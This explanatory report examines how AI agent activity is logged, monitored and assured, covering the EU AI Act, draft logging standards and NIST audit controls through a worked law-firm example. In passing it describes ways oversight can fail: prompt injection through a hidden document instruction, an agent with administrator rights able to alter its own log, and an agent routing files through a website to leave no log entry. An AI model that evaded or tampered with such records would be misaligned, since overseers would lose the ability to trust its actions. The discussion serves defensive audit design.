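# Assurance levels for logging and monitoring of AI agent activity

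## Agent records, monitoring and the meaning of assurance

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to do things such as send email, run code, change files or make payments, often without a person looking at each step. The organisations that run agents therefore keep logs of what the agents do. A log is a time-ordered record of events that software writes automatically, and people mostly consult it after something has gone wrong.

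*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. A day later, the recipient complains that the email contained confidential material. Someone then has to work out what the agent did, whether that broke a policy, and who or what was responsible, using only what the various systems recorded at the time.

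*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) lists "Every external action is logged" among six claims that operators of agents commonly make. A buyer or regulator who hears this claim needs to ask what evidence would show that it is true, and whether any law or standard grades that evidence so that strongly supported claims can be distinguished from unsupported ones.

### From a model's request to its effect

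An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model, usually a large language model, takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software that passes messages to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and usually writes the log. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. An agent's records also depend on both. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that five harnesses, run on the same fourteen tasks with the same model, produced records in five formats, ranging from a chat log to an event database.

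A tool call is a model's request that the harness perform an action, together with the arguments the action needs, such as a recipient's address. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." Several steps occur between the request and its effect, and software can write a record during most of them.

When a user asks an agent to email a document to an outside lawyer, for example, the harness sends the user's message and a list of available tools to the model provider, the company whose servers run the model. The model's reply contains a tool call that names an email tool, a recipient and an attachment. The call carries an identifier, which the harness later attaches to the result so that the model can match the result to the request. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* names this identifier the "call_id" and advises developers to expect several calls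 in a single reply.

All of this traffic passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can keep its own copy. In one set of test runs, Dai and colleagues found that the provider's stored copy of every call matched, byte for byte, a record they had captured themselves. A provider's copy contains what the model asked for and what the harness reported back, but not what the harness did in between.

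The harness now has the tool call and can refuse it, ask the user for confirmation or go ahead. Its log is usually the fullest because it is the only component that handles every stage of the exchange. In Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, the log records whether the user approved a tool action, the user rejected it, or existing permissions let it start automatically. Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* also describes a shared identifier that links every event resulting from one user prompt.

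Sending the email may need permission from outside the harness. An authorization server issues these permissions, called grants, and the agent presents each one as an access token when it calls a service. The server can log which grant it issued, who approved it and when. *AI-Auth* (2026), an early draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has each service decide whether the agent may have access. A later draft has since replaced it. When the agent acts for a user, *AI-Auth* calls for both the access decision and the audit trail to reflect that. A grant log shows that the agent had permission to do something, but doesn't show whether the agent did it.

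When the harness runs the email tool, the operating system starts a process and opens a network connection, and it can record both independently of the harness. A sandbox, a closed-off environment in which an agent's code runs, can do the same. Dai and colleagues had their sandbox log the processes it ran as well as the traffic between harness and model. These low-level records might show that a program contacted a mail server, but a reader would have to guess what the user had wanted.

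Finally the email reaches a gateway, a component that an action must pass through to take effect. A mail gateway handles the messages that leave a firm and can record the recipient, time and attachment of each. Other kinds of action can have gateways too. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system in which a proxy fetches the necessary credentials from a vault and makes certain calls to outside services, without exposing the credentials to the harness. A component in that position handles the action in the form that is actually sent, though it may have no access to the conversation that led to it.

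The harness then returns the result to the model, which either requests another tool or writes a closing message. That message is only text, so it does not prove that the task was done. Anthropic's guide to evaluations gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked", which an evaluator would verify by checking whether the reservation exists in the database.

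Real systems depart from this sequence in ways that affect records. Some tools, such as web search, run on the provider's own servers. Anthropic, as the provider, then carries out the action and reports it to the harness, so the harness log is a second-hand record of that action. In Anthropic's managed system, the session log is stored outside the harness and survives if the harness crashes. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes it as an append-only log of every model call, tool call and result. But the harness still sends the entries, so storing the log separately does not settle who wrote it.

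*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF and not a standard, describes a design in which the user's software, the agent and the outside service each record their own behaviour. Identifiers travel with the request from one to the next, and an auditor later uses them to join the records.

### The document agent and its three logs

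Zhao uses an example invented for teaching that is small enough to follow in full. Nobody ran the agent. A firm has a document agent that may read one matter folder (the papers of a single case), summarise it and email documents from it. The firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its written policy, P-7, is more exact. Before the agent sends an email with an attachment outside the firm, a signed-in person must have approved a grant that covers the email and names its recipient and attachment.

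Three logs hold traces of this activity. Two of them identify an attachment by its hash, a short fingerprint that is calculated from the file and changes if the file does. The grant log also uses a hash to identify the attachment that a grant covers.

| Log | Who writes it | Who hands it to an auditor | What an entry holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent log | The agent, through its harness | The operator of the agent | Tool, recipient, attachment hash, time, and a reference to a grant or to a confirmation |
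| Grant log | The authorization server | The firm's identity team | The grant, the person who approved it, the recipient and attachment it covers, and the time |
| Mail gateway log | The mail gateway | The firm's IT department | Recipient, delivery time, and an attachment hash that the gateway calculates itself |

One email, tx-19, shows how the logs relate. On 4 March 2026, the authorization server logged at 10:02:11 that a user had approved a grant. The agent log shows that the agent sent the email at 10:02:14, and the gateway logged the delivery one second later. On 6 March, the agent sent another email, tx-23, with an attachment, to a press address after a confirmation in its chat window.

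### Logging and monitoring

Monitoring means examining agent activity, live or afterwards, to detect problems and respond to them. It usually depends on logs, but either can exist without the other. The firm in the example could keep an excellent gateway log that nobody opens. An employee could also watch the agent at work and stop a bad email without leaving a record.

Product documentation tends to treat recording and monitoring as the same thing. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, a page for users of its programming agent Claude Code, explains how to export records of the agent's activity to an organisation's own systems. Somebody has to switch the export on, and by default it omits the text of users' prompts and the arguments of tool calls. Following the instructions gives an administrator a stream of events, but the organisation isn't monitoring anything until somebody looks at the events or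 sets up software that raises an alarm about some of them.

Monitoring and auditing also differ in timing. A monitor meant to stop an email has to receive the tool call before the gateway delivers the message. An auditor can come months later but depends on the records the firm has kept. Celigo, which sells software for connecting business applications, keeps the logs of its customers' agents for 30 days by default, and customers can choose another period of up to 180 days. Kühlewind and Birkholz limit their design to auditing after the fact and leave real-time enforcement out of scope. Nian and colleagues also distinguish monitoring from auditing, which they define as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence.

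### Controls and assurance

A control is something an organisation does, or builds into a system, to limit a risk. Zhao mentions an accounting control in which one person approves a payment, a different person makes it, and the approval goes into an independent record. Keeping an agent log, monitoring the log, and requiring a grant before the agent may send an attachment are also controls.

Assurance is justified confidence that a control is in place and works. The firm could point to a control such as a setting that makes its agent ask for approval before each email. The setting gives some reason to think that people approved the emails in March, but not a strong one, because, as Zhao observes, only the record of a run shows what an agent did rather than what its configuration allowed. Confidence about March requires somebody to examine evidence from that month.

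Auditors have a settled procedure for this, called an assurance engagement, in which a practitioner uses evidence to check a statement against criteria. ISAE 3000, the international standard for such work, requires the practitioner to check that the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable before accepting the job. Many statements about agents would fail this check. An auditor could not test "Our agent is safe", for example. Zhao proposes that a claim must name its policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for reaching a verdict.

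"Every agent action is logged" is more specific than "our agent is safe", but it is still vague. It doesn't specify whether reading a file counts as an action, or which of the three logs is meant. It also combines four claims that need different evidence: that a log exists, that nobody has altered its entries since the software wrote them, that it leaves nothing out, and that the logging and any monitoring that depends on it will keep working as they have so far. The firm can prove that a log exists by opening the file, but that doesn't establish the other three claims.

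### Four uses of the word "level"

Anyone who looks for a grade to attach to these statements will find plenty of "levels", and they measure different things.

In product settings, a logging level sets how much detail is recorded. Celigo offers basic, detailed and debug logging for agents. Basic logging records which tool ran, whether it succeeded and what it cost. Detailed logging adds the tool's inputs and outputs, the raw exchange with the model and a trace of the model's reasoning. Celigo recommends basic logging at all times and detailed logging only for troubleshooting, partly because the extra material may be sensitive. A detailed log is more useful to an investigator than a basic one, but either can lack a record of an email the agent sent.

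A requirement level specifies which controls a system must have. For instance, a rule might require only an agent log where an agent reads documents, but also require a gateway log where the agent can email those documents to outsiders. It takes separate evidence to show whether the firm has built the required controls and whether they work.

Maturity levels grade an organisation's practice. A firm whose engineers open the agent log only after a complaint would rank near the bottom, below one with a written review procedure, a named person in charge and regular figures on how quickly staff respond. A supplier's maturity level is useful to know, but good practice across a whole firm is weak evidence about one agent's log for one month.

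An assurance level grades how much confidence the evidence justifies that a claim is true. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026, May draft) applies the idea to attestations, which are signed or otherwise checkable statements that accompany a record. Attestations can have "different levels of assurance" depending on where they come from. They range from an agent vouching for its own actions to a separate verifier having checked evidence about the computing environment that produced the record. The entry for tx-19 could be identical in both cases, but a reader would have better grounds for believing it in the second. A firm can switch on detailed logging, install every required control and run a mature review process, and still have only its own claim that every email is in the log.

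## What the EU AI Act and its draft standards require to be logged

Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, only AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must be able to record events automatically. In July 2026 an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed this requirement. It did not change the wording of Article 12, or of Articles 19, 21 and 26, which cover keeping logs and giving authorities access to them.

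The Act divides most of its duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has somebody develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work. The provider may be a different company from the model provider. If a software company builds a document agent on somebody else's model and sells it to a law firm, the software company is the provider under the Act and the law firm is the deployer.

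### Which agents are high-risk, and from when

The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose brings it under Annex I or Annex III. Annex I lists product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. It covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if those laws require a third-party assessment. Annex III lists uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

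The firm's document agent probably falls outside both. Annex III covers AI that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not AI that helps the lawyers who appear before them. If the firm started using the same agent to rank job applicants, the agent would become high-risk and the firm would become its provider, because Article 25 gives the provider's duties to whoever changes a system's purpose in this way. As amended, Article 25 also obliges the original supplier to help the new provider with documentation, known failure modes and technical access for testing. The supplier has no such obligation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A company selling a general office agent can include this condition in its terms, and the firm would then have to work out the logging without the company's help.

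A system listed in Annex III isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The provider makes this judgement itself and must document it before the system goes on the market. An agent that ranks applicants could not use this exemption, because the Act always treats Annex III systems that profile people as high-risk.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, saying that neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Some agents will be exempt for longer. If at least one unit of a system is lawfully on the market before the relevant date, other units of the same type and model can still be sold without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. The recital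 explaining this rule seems to be written for physical products. It gives no guidance on an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, and whether such an agent stays exempt may depend on whether the replacement counts as a significant change.

Article 12 may not apply in full to products under Annex I. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product law gives equivalent protection, and it may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 in those cases. Machinery has been moved to a part of the annex where the Act's logging duty doesn't apply directly, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules instead.

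### Article 12, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The duty concerns what a system can do, so on a literal reading, a high-risk system with a working log function that nobody had enabled would satisfy it. This matters because logging can be off by default, as with the export of activity records in Anthropic's Claude Code. Article 13 narrows the gap a little by obliging the provider to explain in the instructions for use, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs.

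Under paragraph 2 of *Article 12*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the log function must enable the recording of "events relevant for" three purposes. The first is identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or alters its intended purpose. The second is post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects data on how its system performs once customers are using it. The third is the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation.

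For an agent that ranks job applicants, a log serving these purposes would presumably record each ranking, the model version that produced it, and any time a recruiter overrode the result. It is much less clear whether the log would also have to record every web search the agent made. The Act doesn't define "event", and it requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". In practice, the provider lists the events worth recording. A log could then omit most of an agent's tool calls and still contain everything on the provider's list.

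Paragraph 3 is the only place where the Act names specific fields, and it applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The log of such a system must contain at least:

- the start and end of each period of use, with date and time
- the reference database against which the system checked its input
- the input data for which the search led to a match
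- the identity of the people who verified the result

Even here, the minimum does not require a separate log entry for a face that the system compared with the watchlist but did not match, so an auditor looking for missed matches might have no records to examine.

For nearly all agents, the Act doesn't list any fields to log, though these four are sometimes taken for a general rule. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, part of the company's draft compliance documentation, lists a version of them as the minimum for every high-risk system. That can't be right, since an agent that ranks applicants has no watchlist to name.

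### Keeping the logs and handing them over

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their high-risk systems automatically generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

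Some current products cannot keep logs for six months. Celigo's longest retention period is 180 days, slightly less than six calendar months, which last 181 to 184 days. A deployer using such a product for a high-risk purpose would have to copy the logs elsewhere before they expired.

Two qualifications in these articles affect the quality of the surviving evidence. Each party has to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the harness runs on the deployer's machines and sends nothing back, the provider may have no logs to keep. The duty also covers only logs that the high-risk system itself generates. The IT department's mail gateway is probably not part of the AI system, and if it isn't, neither article requires anyone to keep its delivery log. The firm could then lawfully keep the agent log for the full six months but delete the delivery log after one, even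 if the delivery log was the only record that might have shown that the agent log was missing an email.

Under Article 21, a competent authority can make a reasoned request to a provider for access to these logs, as far as the provider controls them. The article doesn't mention deployers, though Article 26 requires them to cooperate with the authorities more generally.

The July 2026 amendments added stronger powers over one group of agents. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, now supervises systems built on a model that the same company or corporate group developed. It replaces national authorities in this role, except in areas such as critical infrastructure. It can order an operator to give it access to the system and to retain any data the Office considers necessary. It can also copy records on the operator's premises and appoint independent auditors. An operator can be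 fined for giving an incomplete answer to a formal demand for information, but handing over the entire log is arguably a complete answer, even if the log missed half of what the agent did.

### Who checks, and what they look at

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which establishes whether it meets the Act's requirements. For every Annex III use except biometrics, the provider carries out the assessment itself, under a procedure called internal control. Biometric systems need a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national authority, unless the provider has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications in full. Annex I products follow the procedure in their own product law. If that law offers a route without an outside assessor, the manufacturer may choose it only if it has applied standards or specifications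 that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including logging.

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Following one is voluntary, but Article 40 gives a system that does so a presumption of conformity, which means authorities start by assuming that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. For logging, the standard's contents may therefore matter more in practice than the three paragraphs of Article 12.

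Under internal control, set out in Annex VI, the provider verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that the design process and the plans for post-market monitoring are consistent with the documentation. None of these steps involves comparing the log of a running system with another record of the same activity. If the harness of a recruitment agent dropped one tool call in fifty from its log whenever the servers were busy, the provider could easily miss the fault, because the system would still have the log function described in its documentation.

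A notified body has more scope to find missing log entries. Under Annex VII, it can demand further evidence or tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if it isn't satisfied with the provider's. It also carries out periodic audits, during which it may test the system again. A thorough assessor could send a hundred known applications through the agent and count the log entries. But Annex VII doesn't require this test, and notified bodies will never assess most agents covered by Annex III.

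The better argument that the Act applies to logs in operation rests on Article 72. A provider's post-market monitoring must let it evaluate whether its system still complies with the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12. A provider that took this seriously would periodically check that its logs were still recording what they should. But it would be checking its own work by a method it chose, probably with data from the same log. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan. Guidance with a voluntary template is due by 2 September 2027.

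### The two draft standards

Two standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems generally, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one written to support Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international bodies ISO and IEC write the technical specification, and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC adapt it to the Act and add the annex that links each clause to a legal requirement.

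Neither prEN 18229-1 nor ISO/IEC 24970 gives a presumption of conformity yet. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment and voting on 28 May 2026. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the draft's entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, lists 27 July as the end of that stage. ISO/IEC 24970 is further along. It had reached its final draft by June, according to Smith, and a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still showed it at that stage in September. Publication of the European editions is planned for 30 May 2027 (prEN 18229-1) and 14 June 2027 (ISO/IEC 24970), which would leave providers about six months before the first deadline.

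Parts of both texts are free to read. The published sample of the international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), makes risk the main basis for deciding what to log. The organisation considers risk when deciding which events to detect, which detected events are relevant, and which relevant events to record. It can exclude an event at any of these stages without breaching the standard. According to the introduction, nobody can fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

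Some of the binding requirements affect whether a log can be trusted. The log function must produce entries that accurately represent the events. The organisation must identify its requirements for protecting the integrity and confidentiality of the information. The technical documentation must specify how the system handles failures, such as running out of log memory. Other useful measures are optional. Logging "can include" checking that log data is accurate, complete and free from tampering, and a logging component can sit outside the AI system.

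The free sample of the European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), defines an event as a change of state or circumstances. A note extends this to an expected change that does not happen, which is useful for agents because an approval that never arrived could then count as an event. The examples in the text are temperature readings, processor load and the accuracy of predictions, which come from an older kind of AI. They do not include tool calls, though the definition is broad enough to include them. The draft also defines integrity as the "property of accuracy and completeness", so a requirement to protect a log's integrity could cover missing entries as well as altered ones.

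The free sample of the European draft doesn't show whether it contains such a requirement. It ends before clause 5.4.3, "Log protection, life cycle coverage and privacy", and before the clauses on storage and on which events to log. The sample of the international draft ends before clause 6.4, on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, and clause 9, on storage and access. Clause 6.4 is the one most likely to deal with logging that fails unnoticed. Anyone can buy the 24-page European draft, from 90.50 euros according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's listing. People who have read only the free samples can't tell how much protection for logs the standards will require.

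### Whether Article 12 requires tamper-evident logs

Companies that sell logging software often connect Article 12 with cryptography. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12* presents a product called VCCL as a way to meet the article. The product offers "immutable audit traces" with hash chains and signatures, which make later changes to a record detectable. The page does not claim that the law requires these features, but a hurried buyer could easily think so.

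The three paragraphs of Article 12 do not address alteration, signatures or the protection of entries after the software has written them. A plain text file that any administrator can edit could therefore satisfy the article, provided that the system automatically logged the required events in it.

A better case starts from the Act's other duties. Article 9 requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and to adopt suitable measures against them. If an intruder could make an agent reject certain applicants and then delete the evidence, an unprotected log would prolong the harm, and protecting it would be an obvious measure. Article 15 requires a level of cybersecurity appropriate to the risks. Since the July 2026 amendments, the Act itself has allowed a system to meet this requirement by satisfying the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the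 security of digital products. That law requires products to protect stored data against unauthorised modification and to report corruption, which comes quite close to tamper evidence. Article 12 is also meant to ensure traceability, and a log that anyone can rewrite does little to provide it.

This argument works for some systems. A provider whose own risk assessment identifies tampering as a serious threat would struggle to defend an editable log. But the duties the argument relies on are aimed at outsiders. Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties", and the Cyber Resilience Act protects data against changes that the product's user has not authorised. An operator who quietly edits its own agent's log after a complaint is neither a third party nor unauthorised in that sense, yet a regulator or an injured applicant would worry about this case most. So the Act may require a provider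 to protect logs against attackers where the risk warrants it, but it contains no general requirement that logs be tamper-evident, let alone tamper-evident against the people who run the agent.

### Grades and verification

The AI Act sorts AI systems by risk but doesn't grade their logs, and Article 12 refers to a "level of traceability" without giving a scale. The European draft standard sets out "traceability levels" in a table that links characteristics of a possible harm to additional requirements. Under the first row, if the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace it to its cause. The later rows are only in the paid draft, but the clause that introduces the table bases the requirements on the hazard rather than the strength of the evidence, so these are requirement levels, not assurance levels.

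The Act also doesn't prescribe a way to verify a log. Article 12 doesn't contain the phrase "post-hoc verification", although the online guide agentliability-eu interprets it as requiring logs that allow such verification of a system's compliance. CEN's draft comes closer in a note on traceability, which describes logs good enough for an authority to verify that a system was working within its intended purpose. Both the guide and the draft treat the log as the means of checking the agent and assume the log is reliable. Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, as Zhao observes. An authority that obtained the recruitment agent's log under Article 21 would have to devise its own test for the missing fiftieth call, and would need a second record that the Act may not have required anyone to keep.

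## What NIST, internet drafts and national guidance ask of agent logs

A US federal agency checking an agent's log would have more guidance to use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and a companion volume on testing whether each control works. Federal agencies must apply the catalogue to most of their systems, and many companies follow it voluntarily. NIST published the current revision in 2020 and wrote it mainly for conventional software with human users. But an agent is also software, so an agency running the document agent would have to apply the same controls to it.

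The logging controls belong to the Audit and Accountability (AU) family, and most of them contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. AU-5, for example, requires an alert when logging fails, within a time the organisation chooses, so a firm can comply by allowing one minute or a week. FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability*, a page from the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, sets minimum values for AU-10 and AU-12 but leaves the blanks in AU-5 open.

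### Choosing events and describing them

AU-2, on event logging, requires an organisation to list the types of event its system can log, choose which ones to log, and explain why that choice is adequate for investigating incidents. Article 12 of the AI Act does not require such an explanation. Suppose the firm logged every grant and every email its document agent sent, but not the confirmations users gave in the chat window. An investigator looking into tx-23, the email to a press address, would find a sent message and no grant, and could not tell whether anyone had confirmed it. The firm would struggle to explain why its choice of events was adequate.

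NIST's examples of event types include password changes, failed logons and the use of administrator privileges. These help to catch people trying to gain access they shouldn't have. An agent that emails the wrong document has usually logged on correctly and used a tool it has permission to use, so a firm that logged only these events would miss the mistake. NIST also accepts that an organisation may be able to log every file access but leave this switched off because of the load on the system. If the firm did that, its log could not show whether the agent had read papers outside its one matter folder.

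AU-3 lists six things an audit record must establish. The table applies them to tx-19, the email the agent sent on 4 March with an approved grant.

| AU-3 requires | The agent log for tx-19 could show | Difficulty with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Email with attachment sent | The harness might record only that it ran a tool |
| Time | 10:02:14 | The grant log and gateway log use other clocks |
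| Place | The server that runs the harness | The model runs on the provider's servers |
| Source | The harness process | The idea may have come from the user or from text in a document |
| Outcome | The tool reported success | The mail gateway might still refuse the message |
| Identities involved | User, agent, recipient and document | The agent may be using the user's own account |

The source and the identities cause the most trouble. NIST suggests user or process identifiers for both, which is normally enough with a human user, because the user decided to send the email. With an agent, a process identifier identifies only the harness. A document in the matter folder might have contained a hidden instruction to send the file, an attack known as prompt injection, and the log entry would look the same as if the user had requested the email. If the agent also used the user's account, the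 record would name a person who may have known nothing about the email.

An organisation can add fields under AU-3(1), one of the "enhancements" that supplement a basic control. For the document agent, useful additions would be the attachment's hash, a reference to the grant, the model version and the text that prompted the action. NIST warns, however, that records containing a system's inputs may expose personal information, and another enhancement limits that information to the elements identified in a privacy assessment. An agent's inputs are often the only explanation of why it acted, so a law firm would have to decide whether to copy passages from clients' confidential papers into a log that its IT staff can read.

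AU-12, on generating records, requires the system to produce a record with the AU-3 content for the event types the firm has selected. Read strictly, it requires a record of every such event. If the firm has chosen to log every external email and the agent sends 400 in March, a log with 399 entries doesn't meet AU-12. Article 12 of the AI Act, by contrast, requires only that the system be able to record events. A firm could make AU-12 easier to meet by choosing to log less, since AU-2 lets it specify how often, or in what situations, it logs each type of event.

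FedRAMP applies AU-12 to at least all system and network components "where audit capability is deployed/available". That would cover the mail gateway and the authorization server as well as the harness, but probably not a script the agent had just written to do part of the job, unless the sandbox or operating system recorded what the script did.

AU-12(1) adds a combined audit trail, in which the clocks of different components agree to within a tolerance that the organisation sets. A five-second tolerance would be harmless for most office work but too loose for tx-19. Policy P-7 requires the approval to come before the email, and the authorization server logged the approval only three seconds before the agent log recorded the email. With a five-second tolerance, the timestamps alone could not show whether the firm had followed its policy.

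### Whose action it was

AU-10, on non-repudiation, seems to suit agents well, but FedRAMP includes it only in Class D, its class with the most logging controls. AU-10 requires "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed certain actions. NIST's examples include sending an email and approving a purchase, and FedRAMP's minimum covers approving, sending and receiving data.

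Non-repudiation means that people cannot plausibly deny what they did. A common method is the digital signature, which a person makes with a key that nobody else holds. If a lawyer signs an email with her own key, she will find it hard to claim that she didn't send it. When an agent sends the email, the harness would normally hold the key. The signature then shows that something with access to the harness's key sent the email, but the lawyer could still say that she had asked for a summary and the agent had sent the email unprompted.

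The firm can answer her better about tx-19, because the authorization server recorded her approval of a grant that named the recipient and the attachment. For tx-23 it has only a confirmation in the chat window. The harness both displayed the request and recorded the reply, so a faulty or compromised harness could have recorded a confirmation that nobody gave. AU-10 doesn't distinguish between evidence that an agent performed an action and evidence that a person authorised it. The distinction matters less with human users, because the same person usually does both.

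The problem gets harder when a second organisation is involved. According to NIST, often only the system where a request starts records who made it, and later systems record only that it came from an authorised person. The model provider's copy of a conversation may likewise show the firm's account without identifying the lawyer. AU-16 requires organisations to coordinate audit information that crosses between them, and NIST advises them to consider covering this information in their agreements. To check its own log against the provider's copy, the firm would need a contract that settles how long the provider keeps the copy and which identifier both sides record.

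### Protecting the log, noticing failures and reading it

AU-9 requires an organisation to protect its logs and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert somebody if it detects any of these. Its enhancements add methods such as write-once media, storage on a separate machine, cryptographic protection, and a rule that two people must approve a deletion.

NIST's AU-9(4) addresses a risk that the AI Act's security duties largely leave out. NIST notes that people with privileged access to a system who are also the subject of an audit may interfere with logging or change the records, so it limits control of the logging functions to a chosen subset of privileged users. An agent that can run commands as an administrator on the machine that stores its own log poses the same risk. A firm that reads "privileged users" as meaning employees could carefully secure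 its administrators' accounts but forget that the agent runs under one of them.

AU-9 also protects only records that already exist. NIST notes that the write-once requirement doesn't apply to records before the system writes them to the audit trail. If the harness records the wrong recipient, write-once storage will preserve the error.

AU-5 covers logging failures, including software errors, faults in the mechanism that captures events, and full storage. The organisation must alert the people it has named and take any further action it has chosen. Further actions can include shutting the system down, overwriting the oldest records, or no longer generating records at all. The organisation may also choose only to send the alert.

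This flexibility makes sense for software that a whole office depends on, because shutting down the email system over a logging fault might do more harm than the fault. Suspending an agent's email tool would probably do less harm, since the firm's lawyers could send their own messages until the log was working again. An agent can also do much more than a person before anyone reacts. If it sends one email a minute and the alert takes fifteen minutes, about fifteen emails will go out without a record. AU-5(4) provides for a full or partial shutdown when logging fails, unless another means of logging exists, but FedRAMP doesn't include this enhancement in any of its classes.

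AU-6 requires somebody to review the records for inappropriate or unusual activity, at intervals the organisation chooses. Of the controls in its family, it is the closest to monitoring. What counts as unusual depends on who is acting. If a lawyer opens 300 documents at three in the morning, someone should follow up, but an agent might do this every night. The firm would need to work out what is normal for each agent and revise that whenever it changed the model or gave the agent new tools.

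Two enhancements to AU-6 suit agents better than the basic control does. AU-6(8) has organisations analyse the full text of privileged commands, including their parameters, on a separate system. NIST contrasts this with analysing only a command's name. The same contrast applies to tool calls, since sending an email is routine but sending a particular attachment to a press address may not be. AU-6(3) has organisations correlate records from different stores. NIST's stated purpose is organisation-wide awareness, but comparing the agent log with the gateway log could also reveal an email that appears in only one of them. FedRAMP includes AU-6(3) in its two higher classes and AU-6(8) in none.

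### How an assessor checks a control

The companion volume is NIST SP 800-53A, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*. Its fifth revision, released in January 2022, provides procedures for verifying that controls are in place, meet their objectives and achieve the desired outcomes. Assessors can examine documents, mechanisms and activities, interview the people responsible, and test mechanisms or activities by running them under specified conditions and comparing the results with the expected behaviour.

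Each method has two settings, depth (how rigorously the assessor looks) and coverage (how much the assessor looks at). Both can be basic, focused or comprehensive. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which accompanies worked examples for an older revision of the catalogue, explains the differences. At basic depth, the assessor reads a document for required content and obvious errors. At focused depth, the assessor studies it more closely. At comprehensive depth, the assessor analyses it thoroughly enough to have "significant grounds for confidence" that it is correct, complete and consistent. Basic coverage means a representative sample. Focused coverage adds particular items that matter to the assessment, and comprehensive coverage adds further items.

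For the alert in AU-5, for example, an assessor begins with a statement that is either true or false. SP 800-171A, a related NIST guide for organisations outside government that handle sensitive government information, covers almost the same requirement. Its statement, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Audit Logging Process Failure Response*, is that the right people receive an alert about a logging failure within the set time. Suppose the firm has decided that its on-call engineer must get the alert within fifteen minutes, and that the document agent must then lose its email tool.

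The assessor might examine the written procedure, the alert settings and the on-call rota, and interview an engineer to find out whether she knows what the alert means and who can restore the tool. For the test, the assessor could fill the log's storage on a copy of the system, time the alert, and check whether the agent can still send email. At basic level, the assessor might cause only this fault, on one server. With focused coverage, the assessor might add the server that handles the firm's most sensitive matters. In a comprehensive test, the assessor might also crash the logging software, cut its network connection and let its password expire, on several servers and under heavy load.

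If the alert arrived each time, the assessor could reasonably conclude that the firm met this part of AU-5. The agent's log could still be missing emails. A harness that drops one tool call in fifty when it is busy is still logging, so the alert may not go off. An agent that can run code might also send a document through a website instead of the email tool, which would leave no email tool entry even though the logger was working perfectly. The assessor would find these gaps only by comparing the log with another record of what left the firm, and the statement about alerts doesn't require that comparison.

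Agents also make sampling less reliable. In conventional software, the same button usually runs the same code, so a few tests of each function can represent many uses. The document agent may respond to the same request with one tool call one day and six the next, including a combination that nobody thought to test. A larger sample helps, but it is hard to know when it is representative, because the agent's steps are not fixed in advance.

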